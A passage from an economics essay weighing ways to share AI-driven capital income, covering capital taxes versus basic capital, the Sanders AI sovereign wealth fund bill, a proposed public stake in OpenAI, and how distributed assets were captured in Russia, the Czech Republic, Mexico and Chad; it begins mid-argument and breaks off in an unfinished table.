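output = F(K, G(H, AI))

Instructions and machines are of little use without each other. As long as some essential tasks still need people, human thought stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can perform every essential task, instructions become abundant and the supply of machines limits production, so in the long run almost all income goes to whoever owns the machines.

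If the state takes a share *t* of all capital income and divides the revenue equally, the gap between any two people's capital incomes shrinks to (1 − *t*) of its former size. The variance, the model's measure of inequality, shrinks to (1 − *t*)² of its former size. A 50 per cent tax therefore halves the gaps and cuts the variance to a quarter. Taking half of everyone's capital and dividing it equally has the same effect on incomes.

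The imaginary 100-person economy from the beginning shows the similarity. After automation it produced 300, of which 270 went to owners. The table gives income per person, assuming neither policy changes total output.

| Group | No policy | 50% capital tax, paid out as basic income | Half the capital shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large owners | 21.90 | 12.45 | 12.45 |
| Forty small owners | 1.65 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
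| Fifty without capital | 0.30 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

A later parliament could put the fifty back at 0.30 within a year by repealing the tax. If the fifty owned shares instead, parliament would have to take the shares away.

Basic capital is the only policy in the survey that reduces inequality in ownership as well as income. It also grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas a basic income keeps up only if the law links it to capital income. Taxing capital or computing power and paying out the revenue equally reduces inequality in income but not in ownership. Auctioning permits for chips and robots has the same effect, but the state collects the money before anyone builds, when evasion is harder.

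Other taxes do less. Land cannot move abroad, but Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn under 5 per cent of all income, so even taxing all of it would raise little. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), whom they discuss, favour consumption taxes during the transition because a constant rate does not discourage investment. Such taxes weigh more heavily on poor people, who spend a larger share of their income, and would not reach resources that an AI-run economy used for its own expansion. A tax on the use of AI software comes last because its base shrinks.

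These rankings depend on what the model leaves out. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market power unspecified. If one company kept rivals out and AI software scarce, its profits would persist and a tax on AI use would keep raising money. The researchers also speculate that owners would hide or export less capital under basic capital than under a tax. Their analysis assumes that people stay in control of AI and that property law holds, so it cannot show which policy would best survive an attempt at capture.

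Korinek and Lockwood also argue that shares in AI companies work as insurance, even if the model is wrong about the future. If AI disappoints, the shares are worth little but people still have their wages. If AI takes over most work, wages collapse and the shares become valuable. To get this benefit, citizens have to receive the shares before anyone knows which will happen.

### The Sanders bill

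U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in their own stock. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The fund would get half of every class of share, including the class with extra votes that founders often hold.

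The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business. Because the definition includes chip designers and cloud firms, the tax would reach profits that a tax on model makers alone would miss.

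Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. A yearly payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million residents. To pay everyone $1,000 a month at the same rate, the fund would need about $82 trillion.

Even the smaller sum would be hard to raise. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects dividends to cover the payments, though he conceded that many AI companies make no profit. Because the fund would own only half of each company and the other shareholders would be entitled to the same dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is more than this year's total AI-related investment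 in the United States, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts at close to $600 billion.

Citizens would also have no legal right to the money. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, and lets Congress choose between cash, health care, housing and other services. Congress could stop the payments simply by leaving them out of a spending bill. In that respect the scheme resembles a basic income more than basic capital.

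It does better if a company tries to leave. A company that moved its legal home abroad would generally still count as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new entity, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. There is an exception for companies with substantial operations in their new home country, and tax lawyers would look for ways to use it.

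The U.S. Senate bill would also protect the fund against dilution. Whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company has 200 shares, half of them in the fund, and then issues 50 to its staff. The fund's stake would normally fall from 50 to 40 per cent, but under this rule the fund would receive 50 more shares and keep its half.

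This protection has a serious side effect, because it also applies when a company sells new shares to raise money. For example, a company worth $1,000 million, half owned by the fund, might raise $100 million from new investors to build a data centre. The fund would pay nothing and still own half of the enlarged company. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is worth $1,100 million. The fund has $550 million, the new investors have $100 million, and the original private owners have $450 million, which is $50 million less than before. The original owners break even only if the data centre is worth at least twice its cost.

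Companies could avoid this penalty by borrowing or spending past profits, so the rule would favour rich, established companies over young ones that depend on investors' money. Giving the fund an ordinary right to buy new shares at the same price as everyone else would protect it without this effect, but it would need cash to buy them.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. Both leaders represent majorities, and the bill protects the minority party only by requiring consultation on some seats and limiting any one party to four members, though Sanders's office calls the names bipartisan. Members could not hold AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years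 after leaving. They would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and their representatives on company boards would be protected from lawsuits for putting these goals ahead of profit.

In its one sentence on the constitutional question, the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law. They would probably argue that Congress was taking private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. They might also call the transfer a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill calls it an "excise tax", apparently to avoid that second argument, but a court would examine how the tax works as well as its name.

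The bill, now numbered S. 4825, has not become law. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, though supporters could then reintroduce it. Trump could veto the bill if Congress passed it.

### A gift of 5 per cent

OpenAI has offered something much smaller. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Altman discussed the idea with Trump and senior officials, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta would give similar stakes under the broader plan. At OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion, its own 5 per cent was worth $42.6 billion. The value per head is

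share of the company × value of the company ÷ number of people

and the yearly payment is 5 per cent of that, if the company actually earns and distributes the money.

| Public stake | Value | Per resident, once | Per resident, each year at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of a company worth $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $9 |

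Nine dollars a year will not replace anyone's wages. If the company became ten times as valuable, the payment would be about $92. The offer could still be a useful start, since enlarging an existing fund is easier than creating a new one, but it shouldn't count as an answer to mass unemployment. OpenAI's owners also have a reason to make the offer, since it costs them far less than a serious tax might.

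The form of the gift is undecided. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* describes a donation to a public fund that would hold a diversified range of assets. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* mentions another idea among officials, putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. That would be a small version of basic capital, but it would give nothing to adults, who are the ones with jobs to lose. Divided among roughly 73 million children, OpenAI's $42.6 billion would come to about $580 each.

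Reports disagree about how far the talks have gone. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that Trump said he had discussed partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Artvoice's source says the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. The Congressional Research Service found no public details as of July 2026. Even if a company were willing to donate shares, Congress would probably have to act. Fortune (2026) explains that the administration would likely need authorization to hold shares in private companies or would have to route them through a government-affiliated body.

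The government has already bought shares without a fund to put them in. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company as grants. Artvoice estimates that the stake is now worth $67 billion, more than a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth at its $852 billion valuation. That is almost $200 per American, but Americans have received none of it as a dividend. The Intel case shows that a public stake can make a great deal of money, but that the public may receive none of it unless a law specifies who gets paid.

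### When the regulator owns the company

Critics of all these plans object that a government with shares in AI companies would hesitate to restrain them because it would gain from their success. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that the government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. He thinks it could not stay neutral as an owner. He also rejects the comparison with Norway and Alaska, because their funds invest income from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders replies in effect that AI is a public resource too, because its value comes from humanity's books, code and conversations. That is a fair argument for some public share, but it does not justify setting the share at 50 per cent or giving it only to Americans.

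The conflict grows with the size of the government's stake. If breaking up a $3 trillion company would cost its shareholders $1 trillion, a government with a 2 per cent stake would lose $20 billion. With 5 per cent it would lose $50 billion, and with 50 per cent, $500 billion. A finance minister would notice any of these losses, but only the last is likely to dominate the decision about the breakup.

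The government also has an interest in a company's profits even if it owns no shares. American companies pay 21 per cent of their taxable profits in federal tax, so if a break-up reduces profits enough to cost shareholders $1 trillion, the Treasury loses future revenue worth up to about $270 billion. A 5 per cent stake would lose another $50 billion, which adds less than a fifth to the existing conflict of interest. But if the break-up lets rivals and customers earn more, the Treasury recovers part of its lost revenue by taxing their profits, while a stake in the broken-up company recovers nothing. A general tax therefore gives the government an interest mainly in total profits, while owning shares gives it a reason to favour one company.

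The choice of companies therefore matters as much as the size of the stake. If the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, it would lose money whenever a newcomer took their customers. The Sanders fund would acquire half of any newcomer that passed $200 million in yearly receipts, so the government would have less reason to protect the incumbents from new rivals. But the fund would then own half of all the competitors, and it would gain if they stopped competing and raised prices. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) found higher fares on American air routes where the same large investors owned the competing airlines, although other economists have disputed the result. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate rivals, but the fund would still have a financial interest in their coordination.

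Critics worry at least as much about political use of the shares as about lost neutrality, and there is already some evidence for this concern. About two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign. The Congressional Research Service reports that the chip companies Nvidia and AMD gained permission to export after agreeing to share their revenue with the government. Artvoice reports that the government delayed an OpenAI model's release in 2026, while they were already discussing a stake, though Asianet Newsable reports that Altman first proposed one in 2025, well before that delay. Officials were bargaining with companies over money and permission in the same period, which is how a trade of a decision for a stake would come about, though none of this proves that anyone made such a trade.

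To limit the president's influence, the Sanders bill would allow commissioners to be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably applies to most commissions that exercise executive power. The Court upheld the same protection for the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history, and declined to define executive power fully.

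A body that only managed investments might escape the ruling. The proposed commission would sit inside the Treasury and use its votes to push private companies towards goals Congress had chosen, which looks much more like executive power, so a designer should assume that the president could dismiss its members. The commission would hold half the votes in every major American AI company and would win any vote in which a few other shareholders did not vote. A president who filled it with loyal members would then be close to controlling the whole industry, and a scheme meant to share the wealth would have put the president in the first builder's position.

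Defenders can fairly answer that a few executives hold this power now, with less disclosure. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and the Senate would have to confirm new members. Congress could also add a rule that the Court has not questioned, such as requiring a minimum number of members present or a supermajority. If decisions needed five votes out of seven, and no party could hold more than four seats, one party could not act alone. But it could still block decisions, and a president could stop the fund from making any by dismissing members without replacing them.

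### Income without votes, and votes without a president

Non-voting shares would remove the most dangerous part of public ownership, because the fund would collect dividends but have no say in what the companies build. The Intel agreement comes close to this, since the government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. But a large shareholder that always supports the board strengthens the people who already run the company, a problem that shares with no votes avoid. Holders of non-voting shares would still depend on insiders, who can keep dividends low, pay themselves generously or move profitable work to another company they own. A law could require the same dividend for every class of share and let public holders vote only on decisions that could be used to shortchange them, such as dilution, mergers and deals with insiders.

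A golden share, by contrast, gives its holder a veto over major decisions and need not bring any income. The US government required one before it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. A golden share whose veto covered only, say, the transfer of a frontier model to a foreign army would give the government no financial reason to favour the company. The danger is that a single official who holds the veto can demand favours for not using it.

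Independent trustees could vote the shares instead of the government. After the Supreme Court's ruling, they would be safer outside the executive branch, perhaps in a trust that citizens own directly, with trustees chosen by lottery or by a vote of the beneficiaries. They would need a legal duty specific enough for a court to enforce, such as opposing any share issue that reduces the citizens' stake without payment. A duty to "act in the public interest" would be too vague for a judge to apply. Trustees can still become friendly with the companies they oversee, so the trust would need term limits and public voting records.

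Taxing companies without owning shares in them avoids the problem of votes. An excess-profits tax, which Senator Mark Kelly has proposed for AI companies, is meant to fall on rent and spare the normal return that persuades investors to build. In the earlier example of a data centre that earns 20 and needs only 8, a 50 per cent tax on the excess would raise 6 and leave the owner 14. The United States taxed excess profits in both world wars. However, a normal return is hard to define in an industry where most projects are new and many fail.

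Such a tax also raises nothing from a company that reports a loss. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, yet investors valued it at $852 billion because they expected later profits. Shares would give the public part of that value immediately, but would also expose the public to a crash. The Congressional Research Service points to the canal, railway and dot-com booms, in which heavy investment in technologies that did change the economy still ended in large losses. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the fund would own half their shares, and its payments would shrink with the share price.

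A government could combine the two by taxing excess profits and using the revenue to buy ordinary shares across the whole market, registered to individual citizens who could not sell them. Because the government would pay for the shares, the constitutional objection would be weaker, and no official would vote the shares or gain from one company's dominance. The drawback is that this would be slow. A tax that raised $100 billion a year would need 70 years to buy $7 trillion of shares at today's prices, and the first builder may capture the economic system sooner than that.

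## How assets given to the many were captured in Russia, the Czech Republic and Mexico

Several governments have given productive assets to a large part of their population. In the early 1990s, Russia and Czechoslovakia issued vouchers that people could exchange for shares in state companies, a policy similar to universal basic capital. Many Russians and Czechs ended up with little, while managers and financiers gained control of the companies. Over 75 years, Mexico distributed farmland to peasants, who kept their land, but the governing party used it to secure their votes.

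### Russia's vouchers

In late 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of about $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Selling of the State* (1994) reported that there were 148 million vouchers and that the programme had turned 15,000 factories into something like corporations. The vouchers' total face value was only $3.7 billion. People had until the middle of 1994 to bid with them for shares, hand them to an investment fund or sell them for cash. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

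The programme's designers cared at least as much about taking control of the factories away from politicians as about who received the shares. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), who helped plan it, describe its objective as depoliticization, which meant stopping politicians from running companies for political ends. They also explain that political constraints largely shaped the scheme. The main constraint was the factory managers, whose allies in parliament could have blocked any plan that threatened them.

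Managers and workers therefore got to buy shares first. About three quarters of companies chose an option that let these insiders buy 51 per cent of the voting shares at 1.7 times book value. Book values had largely not been adjusted for the inflation of 1992, when prices rose about 26-fold, so insiders paid very little. A typical company then sold 29 per cent of its shares for vouchers, too few for outsiders to outvote the insiders.

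Workers owned many of the insiders' shares, but a worker who sold to an outsider or voted against the director could lose her job. Many companies also kept their own share registers, and in 1994 the managers of an aluminium smelter in Krasnoyarsk deleted an outside investor's stake of about 20 per cent from theirs.

Gazprom, the gas monopoly, gave away 58.9 per cent of its shares for vouchers. As Treisman (2010) recounts in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, 10 per cent of the company went to Gazprom itself, which later sold those shares very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its executives. Workers received 15 per cent, and Gazprom ran the regional auctions for the remaining 33.9 per cent. Its chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, persuaded the government to let him manage the state's remaining shares as well. He had set up rules under which only a unanimous board, on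 which he sat, could replace him.

Meanwhile, many citizens sold their vouchers. In March 1993 a voucher fetched 3,950 roubles, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*. A year later it fetched nearly 50,000, although inflation accounts for much of the rise, and by June 1994 the price had dropped to 20,000. In November 1993 a decree that extended the vouchers' life raised the price by half in a single day, so anyone who knew about it beforehand could have profited. More than 42 million vouchers changed hands on the largest exchange, equal to over a quarter of all those issued, though some will have traded more than once.

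Russia lacked two safeguards that cost little compared with the assets at stake: a share register outside the managers' control, and a law against diluting small shareholders that courts would enforce. In *Voucher Privatization*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) accept that politics largely dictates how such programmes are designed, but argue that politically feasible ones can still work well economically. That may be true of output, but it is less reassuring for the voucher holders, because the concessions that made the scheme feasible went to the people best placed to take advantage of them.

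### Loans for shares

By 1995 the Russian government was desperate for cash, and parliament had banned it from selling its stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way round the ban. Businessmen would lend the government money and manage blocks of shares held as collateral. If the government failed to repay them by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. The government borrowed about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies and never repaid it, and the lenders sold most of the stakes to themselves.

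These figures for five of the companies come from Treisman. The discount is the difference between what the state received and the stake's value at October 1995 stock market prices.

| Company | Winner | Stake | State received | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
| Sibneft | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
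| Norilsk Nickel | Vladimir Potanin | 38% | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
| LUKoil | Its own managers | 5% | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its own pension fund | 40% | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |

The organisers took steps to control who won. Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town, whose airport closed that day. In other auctions, the winner was often a front for the bank running the sale and bid just above the starting price. For instance, Laguna won the Yukos auction with guarantees from two banks, one of them Khodorkovsky's Menatep. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* puts Laguna's total purchase at 78 per cent of Yukos, including 33 per cent won in an accompanying tender.

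The common account is that a few oligarchs stole the Russian economy through these auctions. The journalist Chrystia Freeland called the scheme a Faustian bargain in *Sale of the Century* (2000), and Joseph Stiglitz argued that the oligarchs stripped the companies of their assets and left them close to bankruptcy.

Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but disputes almost every other criticism of them. The stakes made up only 8 to 10 per cent of the Russian stock market's value and were worth less than the Gazprom shares exchanged for vouchers. Only eight of the 87 Russian billionaires on the 2008 Forbes list were involved in the scheme. He also points out that governments usually sell shares below the market price, by about 34 per cent on average in two international comparisons. Buyers faced a serious risk that the Communists would win the 1996 election and cancel the sales.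 George Soros reportedly put the odds at a hundred to one in favour of that happening and refused to invest.

By Treisman's figures, Soviet-era managers gained the most. Those at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz received discounts worth $542 million, compared with $185 million for the three oligarchs in the table. The Surgutneftegaz figure looks too high, because the winner also had to pay off $227 million of the company's tax arrears, but LUKoil's discount alone exceeds the oligarchs' total.

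Treisman's case is strong on scale but weaker on price. Market prices in 1995 were for small lots of shares, whose owners had good reason to expect that whoever controlled the company would cheat them. A controlling block was worth more per share. At the Norilsk Nickel auction, a rival bank offered $355 million, more than twice Potanin's winning loan of $170 million, but the organisers disqualified it. Treisman replies that some of the excluded bidders may not have had the money. Mining Journal reports that Potanin still objects to "treating those deals as evil" and says they were more complicated.

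The government's failure to repay the loans is harder to explain away. By August 1996 Yeltsin had won the election and the stakes had a market value of about $2 billion, so the state could have repaid the $800 million and resold the shares at a large profit. Treisman guesses that officials were too busy keeping a very sick president alive to fight the lenders. He found no concrete allegation of a bribe, but the lenders' political influence would be enough to explain the decision.

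Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62 per cent at the oil companies that oligarchs had bought in the scheme, compared with 46 per cent at the two that Soviet-era managers controlled and 15 per cent at three state-owned ones. Before that, the new owners had spent three years squeezing out small shareholders, partly by diluting their stakes. The growth is therefore evidence that private owners ran the companies better, but it doesn't show that citizens who held a few shares received their part of it.

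If Treisman is right, insiders gained more from the vouchers, an ordinary, lawful programme in which the whole population took part, than from the auctions, a scandal that any newspaper could follow. A designer would then have more to fear from a scheme like the vouchers.

### The Czech funds

Czechoslovakia ran its first round of voucher privatisation in 1992, and the Czech Republic held a second after the country split in 1993. An adult paid about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages, for a book of 1,000 points and could bid them for shares in hundreds of companies. Few people could judge that many companies from a printed list, so private investment funds offered to do it for them.

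Viktor Kožený, a Harvard graduate in his twenties, founded the best known of these, the Harvard Funds, which had no connection with the university. He promised investors more than ten times the price of their voucher book after a year, and other funds made similar promises. Millions of people joined the scheme, and around 800,000 signed their points over to Kožený. In the first round, funds collected about 72 per cent of all points.

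Citizens now owned shares in funds, which owned shares in companies. A separate management firm ran each fund and decided how to vote its shares. Banks in which the state still had large holdings had founded several of the biggest management firms. People who owned very little of the companies therefore controlled them, even though citizens held most of the claims on their profits.

Czechs called what followed tunnelling, as if someone had dug under the factory and carried out its contents. *Tunneling* (Johnson, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2000) defines it as moving assets and profits out of a company for the benefit of those who control it. Those in control can sell the company's products cheaply to firms they own, have the company guarantee their loans, or overpay themselves. They can also increase their share of the company without moving any assets, by diluting small shareholders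 or forcing them out at a low price.

Much of this is legal, even in rich countries. Johnson and his co-authors describe a French family that controlled a company called SARL Peronnet. The family set up a second firm, which only they owned, and it built a warehouse and leased it to Peronnet. Peronnet's rent therefore went only to the family. A minority shareholder sued and lost, because the court accepted that the warehouse served a business purpose and did not ask whether the terms were fair to the other owners.

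A model by Johnson, Boone, Breach and Friedman, from *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis* (2000), shows why small owners are so exposed. A controller who owns a fraction *a* of a company decides how much, *S*, to take from its cash. Whatever she leaves grows by a factor *R*, and she gets her fraction of that. Taking *S* costs her *S*²/2*k* in lawyers, shell companies and the risk of punishment, so *k* is large where the law is weak. She gains most by taking

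S = k(1 − aR)

Suppose the company has 100 in cash, *R* is 1.1, and the law is weak, with *k* at 80. A fund manager who owns 2 per cent of the company takes 78. Someone who owns half takes only 36, because half of what she takes is already hers. If better courts bring *k* down to 16, the fund manager takes about 16 and the half-owner about 7. In this example, good law protects the other owners more than a large controlling stake does. The amount taken, *S*, is the same whether the rest of the shares belong to one pensioner or are spread equally over eight million people.

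In the model, controllers also take more when prospects worsen, because a lower *R* makes leaving money in the company less attractive. Czech managers in failing factories therefore had a strong incentive to take money out quickly.

Kožený moved to the Bahamas. In 1996 his funds merged with an industrial company into a holding company, which was exempt from the rules for investment funds. Shareholders lost billions of crowns. In 2010, more than a decade after the money had moved beyond their reach, a Prague court convicted him of fraud in his absence and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

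The Czech scheme had spread ownership widely and fairly evenly, but it started without a strong, independent securities regulator, which the government created only in 1998. Poland had set one up in 1991 and required much fuller disclosure from companies and funds. Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer compared the two countries in *Coase Versus the Coasians* (2001) and credited Poland's stricter regulation for its livelier stock market, where new companies could raise money. Poland also privatised more slowly and listed fewer companies, so regulation may not fully explain the difference. Johnson and Shleifer write that managers frequently diverted assets to themselves from privatised companies with weak governance, and that measures to prevent this often need political initiatives separate from privatisation.

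### Land that peasants could use but not sell

Mexico's revolution of the 1910s was partly a revolt over land. A 1915 law and the 1917 constitution let the state expropriate large estates and give them to peasants, while the nation kept ultimate control, according to Country Studies' *Rural Society*. *Procede* reports that by 1992 the state had distributed 103 million hectares, just over half the country, to about 3.5 million people in nearly 30,000 communities.

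Most of the land went to communities called ejidos, whose members each had the right to farm a plot. Members could not legally sell, rent out or mortgage their plots, and could lose them by leaving them idle. Private banks would not lend without a mortgage, so a farmer who needed seed or fertiliser turned to a state bank. The government also decided which villages received land and when. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, which governed Mexico under various names from 1929 to 2000, organised the ejidos through its own peasant confederation.

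Officials could punish a village that voted for the opposition without taking back its land, by stalling its request for more land or delaying the loan for next year's seed. *Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast 2008) models how such rewards and punishments can lead people to support a party they dislike. Each voter would prefer another government but fears that their village will lose its funding if it votes for the opposition and the PRI stays in power.

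Albertus, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* with data on Mexican states from 1917 to 1992. Governments gave out more land in election years and in states where rural unrest threatened. Over the decades the PRI lost support everywhere, but more slowly in states that had received more land. If governments had given out land only to relieve poverty, the grants would probably not have followed the electoral calendar.

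The abstract of an earlier version of *Authoritarian Survival and Poverty Traps* also says that growth and modernization eroded support for the PRI, and that land reform substantially depressed long-term growth. A party in that position gains little by helping its voters prosper. States with more land reform may already have been poorer and more loyal to the PRI, which would produce some of the same pattern. To address this, Albertus and his co-authors used instrumental variables, a technique that considers only the part of land reform explained by some outside factor. It is convincing only if that factor affects growth and votes solely through land reform, which nobody can fully prove. The PRI also rigged elections, so its recorded vote is an imperfect measure of support.

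*Revolutionary Land Reform and Its End in Mexico* attributes the ejidos' poverty to population growth, the wider economy and environmental problems, as well as government policy. Many plots were too small to feed a family, whatever the owner's legal rights.

Mexico had no automatic rule for who got land, and people's rights to their land depended on officials' goodwill. After 1992 the government stopped distributing land and began certifying people's plots. Community members could now rent out their plots or sell them within the community, and the community could vote to allow full private ownership. *Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) found that households with certificates became 28 per cent more likely to have a member who had migrated. Some people had evidently stayed only because they would have lost their land by leaving.

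De Janvry, Gonzalez-Navarro and Sadoulet (2014) also studied how the certificates affected elections. Support for the pro-market National Action Party rose by 6.8 per cent of its average vote share, a small shift, and the party that granted the certificates got no electoral reward. The new owners may have stopped fearing the PRI, but De Janvry and his co-authors think it more likely that people with full property rights expect to gain more from market policies.

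### Should citizens be able to sell?

Russia's experience is the obvious argument for the ban on transfers that Growiec and colleagues want. Suppose a share pays 50 a year for ever. An investor who wants a 5 per cent return would pay up to 50/0.05, or 1,000, for it. A family that can borrow only at 40 per cent a year values the same income at 50/0.4, or 125, and may accept 200 when it is short of money. If many informed buyers competed for the share, the family would still get close to 1,000, but Russia in 1993 had few such buyers and many families who were short of money.

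Mexico is the obvious argument against a ban on sale, but the ban was only one of several restrictions on peasants' land, and probably not the one that gave the PRI most of its power over them. The party exploited peasants' inability to borrow against their main asset or leave it. A peasant with a secure title, an automatic right to credit and no duty to farm the plot would have had much less to fear from the PRI, even if he could never sell.

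A ban on selling shares would also do less harm than a ban on selling land, because shareholders don't have to buy seed to earn an income and can still collect their dividends if they move to another city. But parliament would be under pressure to make exceptions for people who need to pay for an operation or a house, and an official who decides which operations qualify would have the sort of power that the PRI had over seed loans. A fixed allowance, such as the right to sell a tenth of the holding every ten years to anyone at the market price, would not require an official's approval.

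Neither policy would have protected the Czechs. Those who handed their points to Kožený delegated control to him without selling anything, so a law against selling would have left them holding the same shares in the same funds. A designer who bans sales still has to decide who votes the shares, and small owners need an easy way to dismiss whoever does.

### Speed, and the case of AI shares

Russia's reformers had good reasons to hurry. Managers were already stealing from state companies, and a Communist victory might have ended privatisation. But a fast programme favours whoever already has information and cash and controls the share register, and in 1992 that was mainly the managers. Mexico spread its distribution over 75 years, which let the PRI decide for decades who would receive assets next. Once the register, the regulator and the rule for who gets what are in place, distributing the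 assets slowly has little benefit.

Shares in AI companies would start from a better position in some respects. The largest American companies already have audited accounts, stock exchange rules and professional investors who sue. Deleting a shareholder from the register, as the smelter in Krasnoyarsk did, would be very difficult. Citizens would also receive part of a working company with a market price, whereas nobody knew what a Soviet factory was worth.

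In other respects, an AI company's assets are harder to protect. A tunneller in Bohemia had to move glass, machines or money. An AI company's most valuable assets are its trained models, staff and access to chips, and the people in control could shift all of these to an affiliate within weeks. AI companies already buy chips and computing power from their own investors, so a transfer at an unfair price could look like ordinary business, as the warehouse lease did to the French court. A law that gives citizens shares in a named company should therefore also cover its affiliates and require independent approval of large deals between them.

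The Mexican comparison fails for a different reason. The PRI kept giving peasants land because it needed their votes and feared their revolts. A government with automated police and soldiers might not need votes or fear revolts, so citizens could lose their shares as well as the freedom to vote as they liked.

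## How public funds were captured or protected in Chad, Iran, Alaska and Norway

A government can also keep productive assets together in a public fund and spend or hand out only the income. Citizens then have no shares to sell cheaply or sign over to a fund manager, but anyone who gains control of the fund can take a great deal at once. Chad, Alaska and Norway set aside oil money for the public in similar ways, and Iran set aside property that its revolutionaries had confiscated.

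| | Chad | Iran | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Foreign oil companies | Owners whose property the courts confiscated | Oil companies, mainly through royalties | Oil companies, largely through taxes |
| Who appoints the people in charge | The president, in effect | The Supreme Leader | The governor | The government, with overseers elected by parliament |
| Who can change the rule | A parliament loyal to the president | The Supreme Leader | Voters for the principal, the legislature and governor for the dividend | A simple majority in parliament |
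| Who receives the money | Ministries | Nobody by right | Most residents, and the state budget | The state budget |
| Who would resist a raid | The World Bank, until 2008 | Elected presidents, without success | Residents who vote | Parliament, auditors and the press |

### Chad's oil law

In the 1990s Chad had oil in the south but no coast, so exporting it required a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon. *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012) reports that Exxon, which led the group of oil companies, refused to go ahead without the World Bank because the companies wanted protection in case Chad tried to seize their investment. The Bank used this leverage to obtain a law on how Chad would spend the money. The Bank's *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*, a set of answers to public questions, offered the law as assurance that Chad would use its oil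 revenue wisely.

The law of January 1999 covered dividends and royalties (the state's share of the value of the oil). The companies paid both into an account in London that the Bank could freeze. After loan repayments, a tenth went into a Future Generations Fund, to support Chadians once the oil had run out. Most of the rest was for "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads. The law did not cover taxes on the oil companies, and these taxes became a substantial part of Chad's oil income.

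A nine-member oversight body, the College, had to approve the spending. Four members came from charities, unions, human rights groups and religious bodies. The other five were a supreme court judge, two members of parliament, the head of the central bank and the director of the treasury. President Idriss Déby could control the College without abolishing it because he had influence over these five. By Gould and Winters' account, his supporters held 113 of the 155 seats in parliament, which chose two of the College's members. He put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank, and in 2004 he replaced the head of the supreme court in violation of the constitution.

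Even so, the College published a report in 2004 describing overpriced goods and contracts awarded without competition. But the College had no power to make the government act on its findings.

Chad's parliament rewrote the law on 29 December 2005, about two and a half years after the oil began to flow. *Loi n°002/PR/06 du 11 janvier 2006* (Government of Chad, 2006) sets the old and new articles side by side. For every 100 in royalties, the division changed as follows:

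| Purpose | 1999 law | 2006 law |
|---|---|---|
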